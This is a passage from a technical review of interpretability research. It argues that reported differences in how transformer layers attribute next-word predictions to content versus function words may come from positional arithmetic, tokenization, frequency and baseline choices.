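Layer 12 is the dominant layer for *the*, but *the* scores no higher there than *door* does. It peaks there only because its scores in all the other layers are below average. A word's dominant layer will be early if its scores start above 0.1 and drift down to it, and late if they start below 0.1 and drift up. A word whose scores stay close to 0.1 throughout can peak almost anywhere, which would explain why the dominant layers of function words are so scattered.

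The first version of the fMRI study reported a similar pattern in GPT-2: early layers had more influence on content words, and later layers had more on function words. In the current version, Rahimi and colleagues instead emphasize that the dominant layer in every part-of-speech category was usually either early or late and seldom in between. They conclude that no particular class of words causes this two-peaked distribution.

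The arithmetic of shares may also explain the two peaks. Words with above-average scores peak in the early layers, where scores vary most from word to word, and words with below-average scores peak at the end, where scores vary least. Every part of speech includes some words of both kinds, so each would show both peaks. The argument is less exact for the fMRI study, which scores only part of each layer. Still, a count of dominant layers is poor evidence that late layers do anything in particular with function words.

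### A second measurement, with a second rise

The fMRI study covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Phi-2 (2.7 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). Its texts are *Pie Man*, *Shapes* and two longer spoken stories of 2,715 and 2,629 words. It shares two models, two texts, two authors and its software with the positional-bias paper, so agreement between their results gives some confidence in the procedure but is not an independent replication.

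Rahimi and colleagues first compared parts of speech using scores for the whole model. The ranking was similar in all three models, with interjections scoring highest and adpositions lowest. Nouns, proper nouns and adjectives were spread widely across the middle, while most function-word categories were close together near the bottom.

Two details of this ranking don't fit a simple contrast between content and function words. Adverbs and numerals, which the study counts as content words, scored almost as low as function words. Interjections scored highest even though a word like *Oh* describes nothing, so something other than descriptive meaning must contribute to their scores.

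For the layers, the study computes one number that it calls word-type sensitivity. It takes the average score $\bar{A}_\ell(k)$ of each POS category $k$ at layer $\ell$ and calculates the variance of these averages:

$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\bar{A}_\ell(k) - \bar{A}_\ell\big)^2 .$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $\bar{A}_\ell$ is the mean of their averages. If all parts of speech score the same, $S_\ell$ is zero.

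In GPT-2, sensitivity peaks early and then declines almost steadily, much as one would expect from the positional-bias paper. In Phi-2 and Llama-2, it falls and then rises again in the middle-to-late layers. This later rise is largest in Llama-2, where sensitivity in layers 18 to 26 comes close to its early-layer level. The rise covers more than a quarter of the 32 layers in this size of Llama-2.

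Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the two larger models do not fully fit a simple account in which early layers are sensitive to word type and late layers are not. This is a substantial qualification, because the clean decline in sensitivity appears only in the smallest and oldest of the three models.

The second rise is harder to interpret, because variance doesn't show which categories differ. If a layer gives nouns and verbs 0.12 each, and determiners and prepositions 0.08 each, the variance is 0.0004. The variance is the same if the layer gives nouns and determiners 0.12 each, and verbs and prepositions 0.08 each, but then content words and function words have the same average. Layers 18 to 26 of Llama-2 might favor content words again, or they might separate the parts of speech in some other way.

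Each category also counts once in this formula, however many words it contains. A rare category such as interjections affects the variance as much as nouns do, though its average is computed from far fewer words. One unusual category could therefore produce much of a peak.

The cause may also be technical. The study scores only MLP sublayers, whose total varies with depth. If the researchers divided the scores by that total, as the reference value of 0.1 suggests, layers with a small total would have inflated shares. For example, two words with scores of 6 and 4 would have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, while scores of 1.5 and $-0.5$, which differ by the same amount, would give shares of 1.5 and $-0.5$. Variance would rise in such a layer even if the model treated word types no differently. Plotting each sublayer's total alongside its sensitivity would show whether this happened.

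Phi-2 is the most informative case because both studies tested it. The positional-bias paper describes word types that converge with depth, while the fMRI study describes a second rise. This disagreement may not come from the model itself, because the studies use different baselines and target words, and may have scored different parts of each layer. They also describe their results differently, and a small second rise is easier to overlook in a plot of a dozen lines all approaching 0.1 than in a plot of the variance among those lines. Scoring Phi-2 with each setup on the same text would show which of these differences matters.

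### The comparison with brain activity

The fMRI study mainly aimed to predict brain activity from attribution scores, using recordings of 147 people who listened to the stories. Scores from early layers fitted auditory regions best, while scores from the last layer fitted a broad range of regions. The broad fit reflects how fast the speaker was talking. The last layer's whole score falls on the most recent word, so adding up the scores of all the words heard during one scan gives the number of words.

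Rahimi and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity to word type explains why early layers fit auditory regions. In GPT-2, the early layers that best fit auditory regions were somewhat more sensitive to word type than the layers that best fit higher-order language regions. The difference had no consistent direction in Llama-2 and was reversed in Phi-2, so the brain data offer no general support for the idea that early layers specialize in word types.

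### Longer contexts and newer models

All of these results come from English text, windows of at most fifty words and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The language matters because English expresses many grammatical relations with separate words. A language that marks the same relations with endings would have fewer function words to compare, and its nouns and verbs would express many of those relations themselves. The newest model tested, Llama-3-8B, dates from 2024, and as of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer or larger models.

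The closest test with longer contexts seems at first to contradict the results above. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2025) gave five models of one to two billion parameters a chapter of *Harry Potter*, with at least 640 words of context for most predictions. It used integrated gradients to score how much each input word affected the model's next-word loss. It then selected the smallest set of words that made up a given share of the total score, such as 60%, and examined their linguistic features.

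The words that mattered most for predicting the next word were associated more with syntactic features. The words that mattered most for predicting a reader's brain activity from the same models were associated more with semantic features and with features of the story, such as characters and speech. At the 60% threshold, the important words for next-word prediction covered about 13% of the semantic features in the context, compared with about 28% for the important words for predicting brain activity. Proietti and colleagues found the same contrast with two other gradient-based methods.

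The syntactic count, however, can include content words as well as function words. Its features are 28 part-of-speech labels and 17 grammatical relations, so a noun that is the subject of its sentence can add to it. The scores also peaked sharply at the beginning and end of the context, and the feature analysis did not average over positions as the sliding window does. The study neither confirms nor contradicts higher scores for content words in early layers. It does show that ten-word windows are far too limited a basis for concluding that next-word prediction relies on content words.

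Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, compared the directions and lengths of the hidden states in a text instead of measuring contributions to a prediction. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and three newer decoders, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B, on 100 paragraphs of about 200 words each.

Their measure is calculated for one token at one layer. For *the*, they compute how similar in direction its hidden state is to every other hidden state in the paragraph, then fit a straight line that predicts the length of each hidden state from this similarity. They call *the* a repelling magnet if the hidden states most similar to it tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. The magnet's strength is the proportion of the variation in length that the line explains ($R^2$), with a minus sign for repelling magnets. If *the* is a repelling magnet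 with a strength of $-0.8$, similarity to it accounts for 80% of the variation in length.

Tokens in a decoder can't attend to later tokens, so Liu and colleagues gave each decoder the paragraph twice and measured only the second copy, where every token can attend to the entire first copy.

The researchers labelled each word as content or function and correlated the label with the word's signed strength at each layer. The correlation reached 0.8 in early layers, because function words were overwhelmingly repelling magnets there, and declined in deeper layers. The three recent decoders showed the same general pattern as GPT-2 and BERT.

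This resembles the attribution result, and it holds for newer models and for contexts of about 200 words, where the attribution experiments used ten or fifty. But it may have a simple cause. If the hidden states of function words are short in the early layers and point in similar directions, then the states most similar to that of *the* will belong to other function words and will also be short. Every function word would then count as a repelling magnet. The correlation would show that early layers keep the two classes apart, but not that either class has more influence on the next word.

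The two lines of research also draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar curves. The positional-bias paper interprets the early difference between content and function words as a sign of lexical processing (work on the words themselves), whereas Liu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that early layers process syntax.

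## Whether late layers really stop distinguishing word types

The attribution experiments found that content words outscore function words in early layers and that the gap closes with depth. In the final layer the gap has to be zero whatever the model does, and in the layers just below it the gap will usually be small for the same reason, so a small gap there doesn't show that the model has stopped distinguishing word types. The January version of the positional-bias paper interpreted the closing gap as a change in what the model does, and concluded that word identity plays only a limited role in deeper layers while position matters increasingly.

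### Why the final layer treats all words alike

In the final layer the last slot has the entire score, and each word stands in that slot in only one of its $P$ windows. Its position-averaged score there is therefore

$$A_L(w) = \frac{1 + 0 + \dots + 0}{P} = \frac{1}{P}.$$

With ten-word windows, this value is 0.1 for every word, whether a model relies almost entirely on nouns or ignores them.

The January version points this out but treats the approach to $1/P$ in the layers below as a finding about the model. But the same arithmetic applies to those layers, in proportion to the share of the score already in the last slot.

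### A constant preference with a shrinking gap

Let $q$ be the fraction of a layer's score that falls outside the last position. Suppose half the words in a text are content words and, outside the last position, a position holding a content word always scores 1.5 times as much as one holding a function word. The last position gets the remaining $1-q$, whatever word it holds.

The nine other slots in a ten-word window average $q/9$ each. Content slots then get $1.2q/9$ and function slots $0.8q/9$, since 1.2 is 1.5 times 0.8 and the two numbers average 1. Adding up a word's ten scores and dividing by ten gives

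$$A_{\text{content}} = \frac{(1-q) + 1.2q}{10} = \frac{1+0.2q}{10}, \qquad A_{\text{function}} = \frac{(1-q)+0.8q}{10} = \frac{1-0.2q}{10}.$$

| Score outside the last position | Content slot relative to function slot there | Content average | Function average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 times | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 1.5 times | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.004 |
| none | nothing to compare | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

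The preference for content words is identical in the first two rows, but the gap in the second row is one-sixth as large. A plot of these averages would make it seem that the model distinguishes less between word types as depth increases.

Word-type sensitivity, the variance that the fMRI study uses, exaggerates the decline because it squares the deviations. It falls by a factor of 36 between the first two rows.

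A stronger preference would not restore the gap. If function slots outside the last position scored zero and $q$ were 10%, content words would average 0.11 and function words 0.09. That gap of 0.02 is the largest possible for such a layer, and it is still smaller than the gap in the first row, where the preference is moderate.

Some of these assumptions are only for convenience. If content words made up 60% of the text, the two groups' deviations from 0.1 would differ in size, but both would still shrink with $q$. A more important assumption is that the last slot takes the same share whatever word it holds. If determiners in that slot took a larger share than nouns, the gap could close sooner or even reverse.

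The calculation also requires non-negative scores. Suppose that in one layer the content slots outside the last position add up to $+0.3$ and the function slots to $-0.3$. The total outside the last position is zero, yet content words average 0.16 and function words 0.04. When scores can cancel like this, a wide gap between the two averages can persist until the final layer, where every slot except the last scores exactly zero.

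One result in the January version suggests that such cancellation may occur. When the researchers identified each word's dominant layer separately at each position, early layers dominated the largest group of words at every position, including the last. If all shares lay between 0 and 1, no layer could exceed the final layer's share of 1 at the last position. Either some early shares exceed 1, with negative shares elsewhere in the window offsetting them, or the researchers scaled these scores differently. The convergence is therefore certain only in the final layer, though it is likely in the layers below.

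### How quickly the score moves to the last slot

How much of the measured decline this explains depends on $q$ at each layer. A good guide to $q$ is the recency fraction from the positional-bias paper, which is the share of a layer's score on the last 20% of positions. In a ten-word window these are the last two words, so an even spread would give 0.2. The fraction is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in the early layers and rises with depth to nearly 1 in the final layer.

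The primacy fraction, the share on the first two words, instead peaks in the early layers and then settles at a lower level, under 0.15 in most layers. Models also differ more on this measure. Llama-3 and GPT-Neo start above 0.25, while Phi-2 stays low throughout. GPT-Neo's primacy fraction also rises and falls in the early layers, which the researchers connect to the model's alternation between layers that attend to the whole context and layers that attend only to nearby words.

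If the last two positions together hold at most 40% of an early layer's score, at least 60% lies outside the last position. The first row of the table is therefore a cautious guess for early layers, and the last two rows are realistic for the top of the network. The shift from the first row to the last two could produce most of the observed convergence, even if the model gave nouns and determiners the same relative weight throughout.

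Part of this movement toward the last slot comes from how a decoder is built. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as a mixing step that combines part of a slot's existing content with content from the slots that attention can reach. Because a decoder's attention reaches only backward, the last slot can receive content from the others but can't pass any to them.

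In this description, let $k_t$ be the fraction of the last slot that layer $t$ carries over from the same position. The weight of layer $\ell$'s last slot in the final output is then the product of these fractions over all the layers above it:

$$r_\ell = \prod_{t=\ell+1}^{L} k_t .$$

No factor is larger than 1, and going up one layer removes one factor, so $r_\ell$ never falls with depth. At the top no factors are left, so $r_\ell$ equals 1.

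In an imaginary model with twelve identical layers and $k_t = 0.9$ in each, the last slot's weight is 0.31 at layer 1, 0.53 at layer 6, 0.90 at layer 11 and 1 at layer 12. With the constant preference from the table, the gap between content and function words at those layers shrinks from 0.027 to 0.019 to 0.004 to 0, even though no layer has specialized in anything.

The mixing description leaves out a real transformer's MLPs and normalization steps. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between predicted and measured influence profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for an earlier theory that ignored residual connections. This supports the description for whole models, but they didn't measure slots at intermediate layers.

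The architecture doesn't determine how early the last slot gathers the information it will use. If attention draws little from earlier slots in the upper half of a network, the last slot holds nearly all of that information long before the top. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found something close to this in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On ten grade-school math problems, they skipped one layer at a time for earlier slots only and measured the effect on later slots. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top.

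Csordás and colleagues also replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an average hidden state in the 8-billion-parameter version. On an arithmetic question, this changed the model's answer probabilities until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. On a question that required combining two facts, the effects were less regular in the lower half but again small in the upper half. These tests used individual prompts and did not compare word types. If the pattern is general, however, hidden states outside the last position have so little effect in the upper half of this model that replacing them there could not reveal a difference between nouns and determiners.

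An earlier experiment suggests that the pace also depends on the task. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens with random vectors at a chosen layer and let the model continue. When asked for a country's capital, three 32-layer models did as well as usual if the replacement came in roughly the top 30% of layers. On sums of single-digit numbers, a model trained for mathematics did as well as usual only if the replacement came in the top 10%. On questions about a paragraph of text, Llama-2-7B recovered its normal accuracy when the replacement came after 25 to 27 layers, while Mistral-7B and Yi-6B never fully did. The pace may also be different for short windows of story text, such as those in the attribution experiments.

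Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tried a more selective replacement. In a question about the capital of Italy, they replaced the slot of *Italy* with the slot of *France* from another prompt. The models answered *Paris* if the replacement came early enough, but still answered *Rome* if it came in the top third of the network. By then, the contribution of *Italy* had already moved to another slot, as in the two-word example. A score by slot at that depth would be close to zero for both *Italy* and *the*, even though the answer depends on *Italy* more than on any other word. The similar scores therefore would not show that the model treats the two words alike.

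### Dominant layers and the entropy check

The same calculation reproduces the drift that determines a word's dominant layer. With a constant preference, the function-word average rises toward 0.1 as $q$ falls, so it peaks in the final layer, while the content-word average peaks early. In the current version of the fMRI study, Rahimi and colleagues say that late layers often dominate because scores concentrate on recent positions.

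A peak in a middle layer would be more informative, because a word can only peak there if it scores above the 0.1 it gets at the end. The first version of the fMRI study reported such a peak at layer 5 of GPT-2, which was dominant for an unusual number of words, especially function words. A constant preference for content words doesn't produce this pattern, but inflated shares could if the sublayer total at layer 5 is small.

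Rahimi and colleagues checked whether their averaging could have produced the concentration. Before averaging, they computed the entropy of the raw scores in each window, which is zero when one word has the whole score. Entropy fell with depth, so the scores in individual windows do become more concentrated.

That settles the question about averaging, but it has little bearing on word types. In the calculation above, a window's entropy is about 2.9 bits when 60% of the score lies outside the last position and about 0.8 bits when 10% does. Removing the preference for content words would change the 2.9-bit figure by less than 0.02 bits, so falling entropy is equally compatible with a preference that fades and one that stays the same.

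Rahimi and colleagues also caution that the concentration may partly reflect the architecture, because the model predicts from the last position only. They therefore present the last layer's pattern as a description of what its scores contain, not as evidence that the model has learned to specialize. This is the right way to treat the final layer. For the layers below, the interventions on Llama 3.1 and the older models suggest that training has some influence on how early the concentration begins.

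### What the revised version reports instead

The abstract of the revised positional-bias paper no longer claims that early layers favor content words over function words and that late layers stop distinguishing the two. It reports instead that function words show a stronger recency bias and content words a stronger primacy bias.

Over most of the network's depth, function words have a higher recency fraction than content words, and content words have a higher primacy fraction. A word like *the* gets a larger share of its score from appearing just before the prediction than a word like *door* does, and a smaller share from appearing at the start of the window.

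The researchers checked these differences with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "content" and "function" among the words and recomputes the difference, here 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing many layers will produce some large differences by chance, so the researchers applied a false discovery rate (FDR) correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the layers that pass. They also compared the four models and found that each difference had the same direction in all four over most of their depth.

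This is a more careful analysis than the January version's, and chance is probably not the explanation. The test can't tell, however, whether function words have a special relation to recent positions. A constant preference for content words outside the last position would pass it too. Here are the fractions for the invented model from the table, with each group's score divided by that group's own total:

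| Score outside the last position | Recency fraction, function words | Recency fraction, content words | Primacy fraction, function words | Primacy fraction, content words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Function words have a higher recency fraction and content words a higher primacy fraction, even though the preference for content words is exactly the same at positions 1 to 9. Function words score lower at those positions, so the one position where they score as high as other words makes up a larger share of their total. The revised finding may therefore be the January finding in another form.

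Another plausible explanation is that the positions do matter. Just before the predicted word, *the* indicates that a noun or an adjective is coming. Seven words earlier, it provides very little information about the predicted word, whereas *door* may still indicate the topic. Both explanations could be true.

The revised finding, that content and function words have different recency fractions in most layers, counts against the idea that late layers stop distinguishing word types. If a layer gave both classes the same score at every position, their recency fractions would also be equal. Most layers therefore still treat the two classes differently, including many where the position-averaged scores have become close.

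The paper's check with fifty-word windows, in which the recency fraction covers the last ten words, doesn't help determine whether the preference fades or stays constant. The averages in the invented model become $(1 \pm 0.2q)/50$, or 0.0224 and 0.0176 when 60% of the score lies outside the last position, and they converge on 0.02 in the same way. The check does show that recency grows with depth in fifty-word windows as well as ten-word ones. The revised paper's appendix summary still describes word-type sensitivity as isolated to early layers, which is hard to reconcile with differences in recency and primacy that extend to much later layers.

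### Comparing words at the same position

A comparison at matched positions would avoid most of these problems. For each layer, one would take all the content words that stand at position 4, say, and compare their average score with that of all the function words at position 4. Repeating this for every position except the last would show the preference directly:

- A constant preference would give the same ratio at every layer that still has some score outside the last position. In the invented model it would be 1.5 throughout.
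- If late layers really lost interest in word type, the ratio would fall toward 1 with depth.
- If function words had a special advantage close to the prediction, the ratio would be lower at position 9 than at position 1 within the same layer.

Researchers could do this without running the models again, because Rahimi and colleagues store the scores as one row of ten numbers per word. The main difficulty is in the top layers, where the ratio divides one tiny number by another and numerical error dominates the result. Negative scores would also make a ratio misleading, so it would be safer to report the difference between the two averages alongside the total size of the scores outside the last position.

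Comparisons at matched distances exist for whole models, but not for single layers. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, removing the content words five or more tokens back raised perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word) by about 65%, while removing as many random words raised it by 17%. Removing function words did not raise perplexity more than removing the same number of random words.

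A later result for transformers points to the same conclusion. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measured how much usable information remains when the more distant context contains only certain parts of speech. In mid-range context, keeping only nouns lost 20% of the information, keeping only nouns and verbs lost 13%, and keeping only function words lost considerably more. In long-range context, keeping only content words improved predictions, possibly because the model had less opportunity to overfit.

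Content words away from the prediction point therefore matter more to the model as a whole, as the calculation assumed. Their contribution must pass through every layer to reach the output. In the late layers, most of it is in the last slot, where scoring by slot cannot separate what came from *names* and *write* from what came from *the*. Even a comparison at matched positions would miss the contribution in that slot. Recovering it would take a method that tracks each input word, such as DePass.

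## Why content words score higher in early layers

Content words score higher than function words in the lowest layers, where more than half of the score still lies outside the last slot and a difference between word types can therefore appear. The model may rely more on content words when it predicts the next word. But content words also take up more tokens, occur less often and may have longer embeddings, and each of these properties could raise their conductance scores even if the model used all words alike.

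### Words with more tokens

A word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, which raises the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. Suppose a ten-word window has twelve tokens because two of its words take two tokens each. If a layer isn't sensitive to word type and gives every token an equal share, a two-token word scores 2/12, or 0.167, while a one-token word scores 1/12, or 0.083.

A smaller imbalance would be enough to explain the reported result. If five content words average 1.4 tokens, five function words take one token each, and the score is split evenly across tokens, content words average 0.117 and function words 0.083. This gap would shrink in deeper layers as more of the score moves to the last position. If that position gets the same share whatever word it holds, the gap is 0.020 when 60% of the score lies elsewhere and 0.003 when 10% does. Word length could therefore produce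 both the early difference and its disappearance in later layers.

Real tokens don't get equal shares, though. The three pieces of a rare noun might together score about as much as a one-token common noun, in which case adding them up would be correct. Neither the January version of Rahimi and colleagues' positional-bias paper nor the fMRI study reports a control for this. The best control would use only one-token words, such as *door* and *the*, and compare them within the same window, because a word's share also depends on how many tokens its neighbors have.

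### Rare words and common words

In the English web texts, the average determiner is more than a hundred times as frequent as the average noun, so a score that rises with rarity would appear to depend on word class. Unlike with word length, the scores could still be right, because a model may really rely more on rare words, and the mistake would be only in attributing the difference to word class. If rarity explains the difference, very common nouns such as *time* should score much like function words.

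The thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) found a frequency effect that also weakens with depth, using a method other than attribution. It fitted a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of each layer and computed how improbable each token's hidden state was. Frequent tokens lay near the center and rare tokens at the edge. Over 5,000 sentences, this improbability correlated strongly with log frequency in the lower layers of all three models tested, and the correlation weakened toward the top. The result makes frequency a serious candidate for the cause of the attribution effect but doesn't prove it, because a hidden state far from the center need not contribute more to a prediction.

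Neither attribution study reports a control for frequency. Matching nouns with determiners of the same frequency would be difficult, because nearly all of the most frequent words are function words and the positional-bias texts contain only about 5,900 words. Comparing rare nouns with common nouns would be easier. If rare nouns outscore common nouns by about as much as nouns outscore determiners, frequency would explain most of the gap between nouns and determiners.

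### Embedding length and the baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance between a word's embedding and its baseline, which is the embedding's length when the baseline is zero. If two embeddings have the same average gradient along their own direction and one is 25% longer, the longer one scores 25% higher. For example, in a window with five content words of length 1.0 and five function words of length 0.8, each content word would score 0.111 and each function word 0.089, assuming equal average gradients and scores that sum to 1.

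Whether function words have shorter embeddings depends on the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that earlier research found much shorter embeddings for frequent tokens than for rare ones. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites a negative correlation between frequency and embedding length in BERT.

The relationship between token frequency and embedding length is more complicated in decoders. Many models use a single matrix both to look up the starting vectors of tokens and to convert the final hidden state into logits, a practice called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots embedding length against token frequency in two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, after 10,000 training steps. In the tied version, length rose with frequency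 up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell for the most frequent tokens. In the untied version, the input embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values, and nearly all had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0.

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B tie their embeddings, while Llama 3 does not. If embedding length caused most of the early-layer effect, the effect should be weaker in Llama 3. The evidence is mixed. Content words had early dominant layers less consistently in Llama 3, but Rahimi and colleagues describe the layer-by-layer averages as nearly identical in all four models. The OLMo measurements also come from early in training, and a fully trained model could look different. Even after full training, the embeddings of rare words may remain partly arbitrary. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that only the 100 most common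 words end up with vectors unrelated to their random starting points.

Embedding length probably matters less than the formula implies, because decoders normalize each vector before attention and before the MLP. Doubling an embedding's length therefore doesn't change the input to the first attention step. Length matters mainly in the residual connection, which carries the original vector to later layers without rescaling it.

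Length may also reflect how informative a word is. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) compared contextual embeddings with the least informative one in its sample. In RoBERTa and Llama 2, an embedding's squared distance from this reference vector was roughly proportional to how far it shifted the model's predicted distribution of words. This supports the argument of Sundararajan and colleagues that vectors near zero represent unimportant words, but the result is for contextual embeddings, not the ones the model looks up at the start. If it also holds for the latter, correcting for length would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

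The fMRI study measures distance from token 0 in GPT-2's vocabulary, the exclamation mark, instead of from zero. A word therefore tends to score low if its embedding is close to the exclamation mark's. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* found that rare tokens occupy a different region from frequent tokens in RoBERTa. If GPT-2's embeddings are arranged similarly, function words lie closer to a common punctuation mark than rare nouns do. Both baselines could then raise the scores of content words, the zero baseline through the length of their embeddings and the exclamation mark baseline through their distance from a frequent token. The agreement between the two studies therefore doesn't rule out the baseline as the cause.

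Neither study reports average embedding lengths by part of speech or results for a second baseline. One could settle the matter by repeating the analysis with several baselines, such as zero, the average embedding and randomly chosen text, and checking whether the gap between nouns and determiners stays about the same size.

### Scores below zero

A word can have a large influence but a low average score if it raises the logit in some windows and lowers it in others. Suppose *the* contributes 3 in half of its windows and $-1$ in the other half, while *door* always contributes 1.5. The average for *the* is 1, below *door*'s 1.5. But the average absolute contribution of *the* is 2, so it has the greater influence.

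Function words might well behave this way, since *the* raises the logit of a noun and lowers that of a verb. The positional-bias paper limits the problem by scoring the model's top prediction, which is usually a token that the context supports. The fMRI study scores the actual next word, which may more often be a word that the context makes less likely. Neither paper reports how many of its conductance scores are negative for each part of speech. Those counts, along with averages of the absolute values, would show how much of the gap comes from cancellation.

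### Scores for words that carry no information

Attribution methods can also favor some words even when no word carries any information about the answer. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, created a task that is impossible to learn. They filled 20-token sequences with random arrangements of *table*, *the* and a full stop, and gave each a random label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, to predict the labels, and the models did no better than chance. For each test sequence, they recorded which token an attribution method scored highest.

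Without bias, *table*, *the* and the full stop should come first equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. For integrated gradients, it was 0.03 in BERT and 0.14 in ModernBERT, averaged over ten training runs. A plain gradient reached 0.30 in ModernBERT. The bias can come from the method, the model or both. It need not favor nouns, but a difference between *table* and *the* in such scores is not by itself evidence that a model uses word type.

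Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test for layer conductance in decoders. Such a test could compute the scores for the logit of a randomly chosen token instead of the predicted one. If nouns still outscored determiners by as much, the gap would have little to do with how these words help the model predict the next word.

A single regression on the existing data could examine several explanations together by predicting each word's early-layer score from its number of tokens, its log frequency, the distance of its embedding from the baseline and its word class. The scrambled version of *Pie Man* would also be useful, because scrambling leaves the first three properties unchanged.

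### Deleting content words and function words

Deletion experiments only compare a model's predictions before and after removing words, so they avoid the problems with baselines, embedding lengths and negative scores. Word frequency is still a problem, because deleting function words also means deleting common words.

The older models in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). The researchers deleted content words or function words from a context of 300 tokens but left the nearest 5, 20 or 100 tokens intact. The models read whole words, so each word was one token regardless of its length. Because the texts contained slightly more content words than function words, the researchers compared each deletion with a control in which they deleted the same number of words at random.

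The random control also removes about half of the content words, yet with the nearest five tokens intact it raised perplexity by only 17%, compared with 65% for deleting all content words. The remaining content words apparently make up for much of what is missing. A single noun may therefore matter much less than nouns do as a group, which limits what we can conclude from this result about scores for individual words.

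The researchers acknowledge that their losses are upper bounds, because the models had never encountered text with such gaps in training.

*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* addresses this problem by training a new model for each kind of alteration. All the models had the GPT-2 architecture and learned from about 100 million words of Wikipedia. The researchers altered 512 tokens of context and left the text after them intact. They then calculated the proportion of usable information that the alteration had removed:

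$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\text{loss with altered context} - \text{loss with full context}}{\text{loss without that context} - \text{loss with full context}} .$$

A value of 0 means the alteration removed nothing useful, and 1 means the altered context was no more useful than no context. The 20% loss from keeping only nouns corresponds to a value of 0.2 and applies to the first 256 tokens after the altered part.

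Other alterations show that the advantage of nouns doesn't come only from names or topic. Keeping only named entities and quantities removed 39%. Replacing the context with earlier text from the same document, which usually has a similar topic, removed 55%. Word order also matters. Shuffling all the words removed 41%, about twice as much as keeping only the nouns, while shuffling words only within groups of three removed 14%.

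In a separate test, keeping only the frequent words gave better predictions than keeping only the rare ones, so rarity alone doesn't make a context word useful. However, the frequent words made up 80% of the text, which gives them an advantage. The paper's sample of the frequent-word text also contains no function words, so the test may compare only common content words with rare ones.

Retraining removes the effect of unfamiliar input, but it also changes what the experiment measures. A model trained on text without *the* can often infer where *the* would have been, so its good predictions show that the word is redundant in distant context, not that an ordinary model ignores it. When the researchers altered the context only at evaluation, deletions that had little effect on retrained models made predictions substantially worse. Neither version of the experiment exactly matches attribution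 scores, which describe ordinary models, because one version retrains the model and the other gives it unfamiliar input.

### Which context words drive a prediction

These experiments compare whole classes of words. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) instead measures the contribution of individual words in the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a decoder from Meta.

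Like DePass, their method carries a separate vector for each input token through the network. Attention is easy to divide up in this way, because once the model has computed the attention weights, its output is a weighted sum. The MLP is not linear, so Oh and Schuler replace its activation function with the tangent line at the value the model actually computed. At the end, the vectors and a leftover bias term add up exactly to the model's logits. Subtracting the part that belongs to word $k$ gives a new probability for the next word $w_{i+1}$, and the word's importance is

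$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 P(w_{i+1}\mid \text{all words}) - \log_2 P(w_{i+1}\mid \text{all words except } k).$$

If *names* has an importance of 1 for the prediction of *door*, subtracting *names* halves the probability of *door*. For a word with several tokens, the method subtracts all of them at once. Negative values were much less common than positive ones, which suggests that words that lower the next word's score may be a minor problem for conductance too. The comparison is loose, because the attention weights in this method still reflect the subtracted word.

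Oh and Schuler took the most important context word for each of 162,882 predicted words and used regression to find out what explained its importance. The best predictor was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} .$$

*Wedding* and *groom* have a high PMI, as do *medical* and *hospital*. A direct grammatical link between the two words was the next strongest predictor. Whether they referred to the same person or thing added little.

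This suggests that content words tend to matter more mainly because they have stronger associations with particular other words. *Wedding* makes a small group of words much more likely, while *the* occurs with almost every noun and so does little to distinguish *door* from *wall*.

Function words close to the predicted word still matter, however. In a second experiment, Oh and Schuler checked how often the most important words in a sentence were also the ones grammatically linked to the predicted word. If the predicted word had two such links, they looked at the two most important words. They compared this rate with the rate for earlier words chosen at random from the sentence.

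| Grammatical link | Match for the most important words | Match for random words | Average PMI of neighboring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 83% | 36% | 4.36 |
| Parts of a compound | 80% | 40% | 4.97 |
| Verb and direct object | 70% | 22% | 0.91 |
| Subject and verb | 61% | 40% | 1.38 |
| Preposition and noun | 52% | 28% | $-0.29$ |
| Determiner and noun | 52% | 37% | 1.51 |

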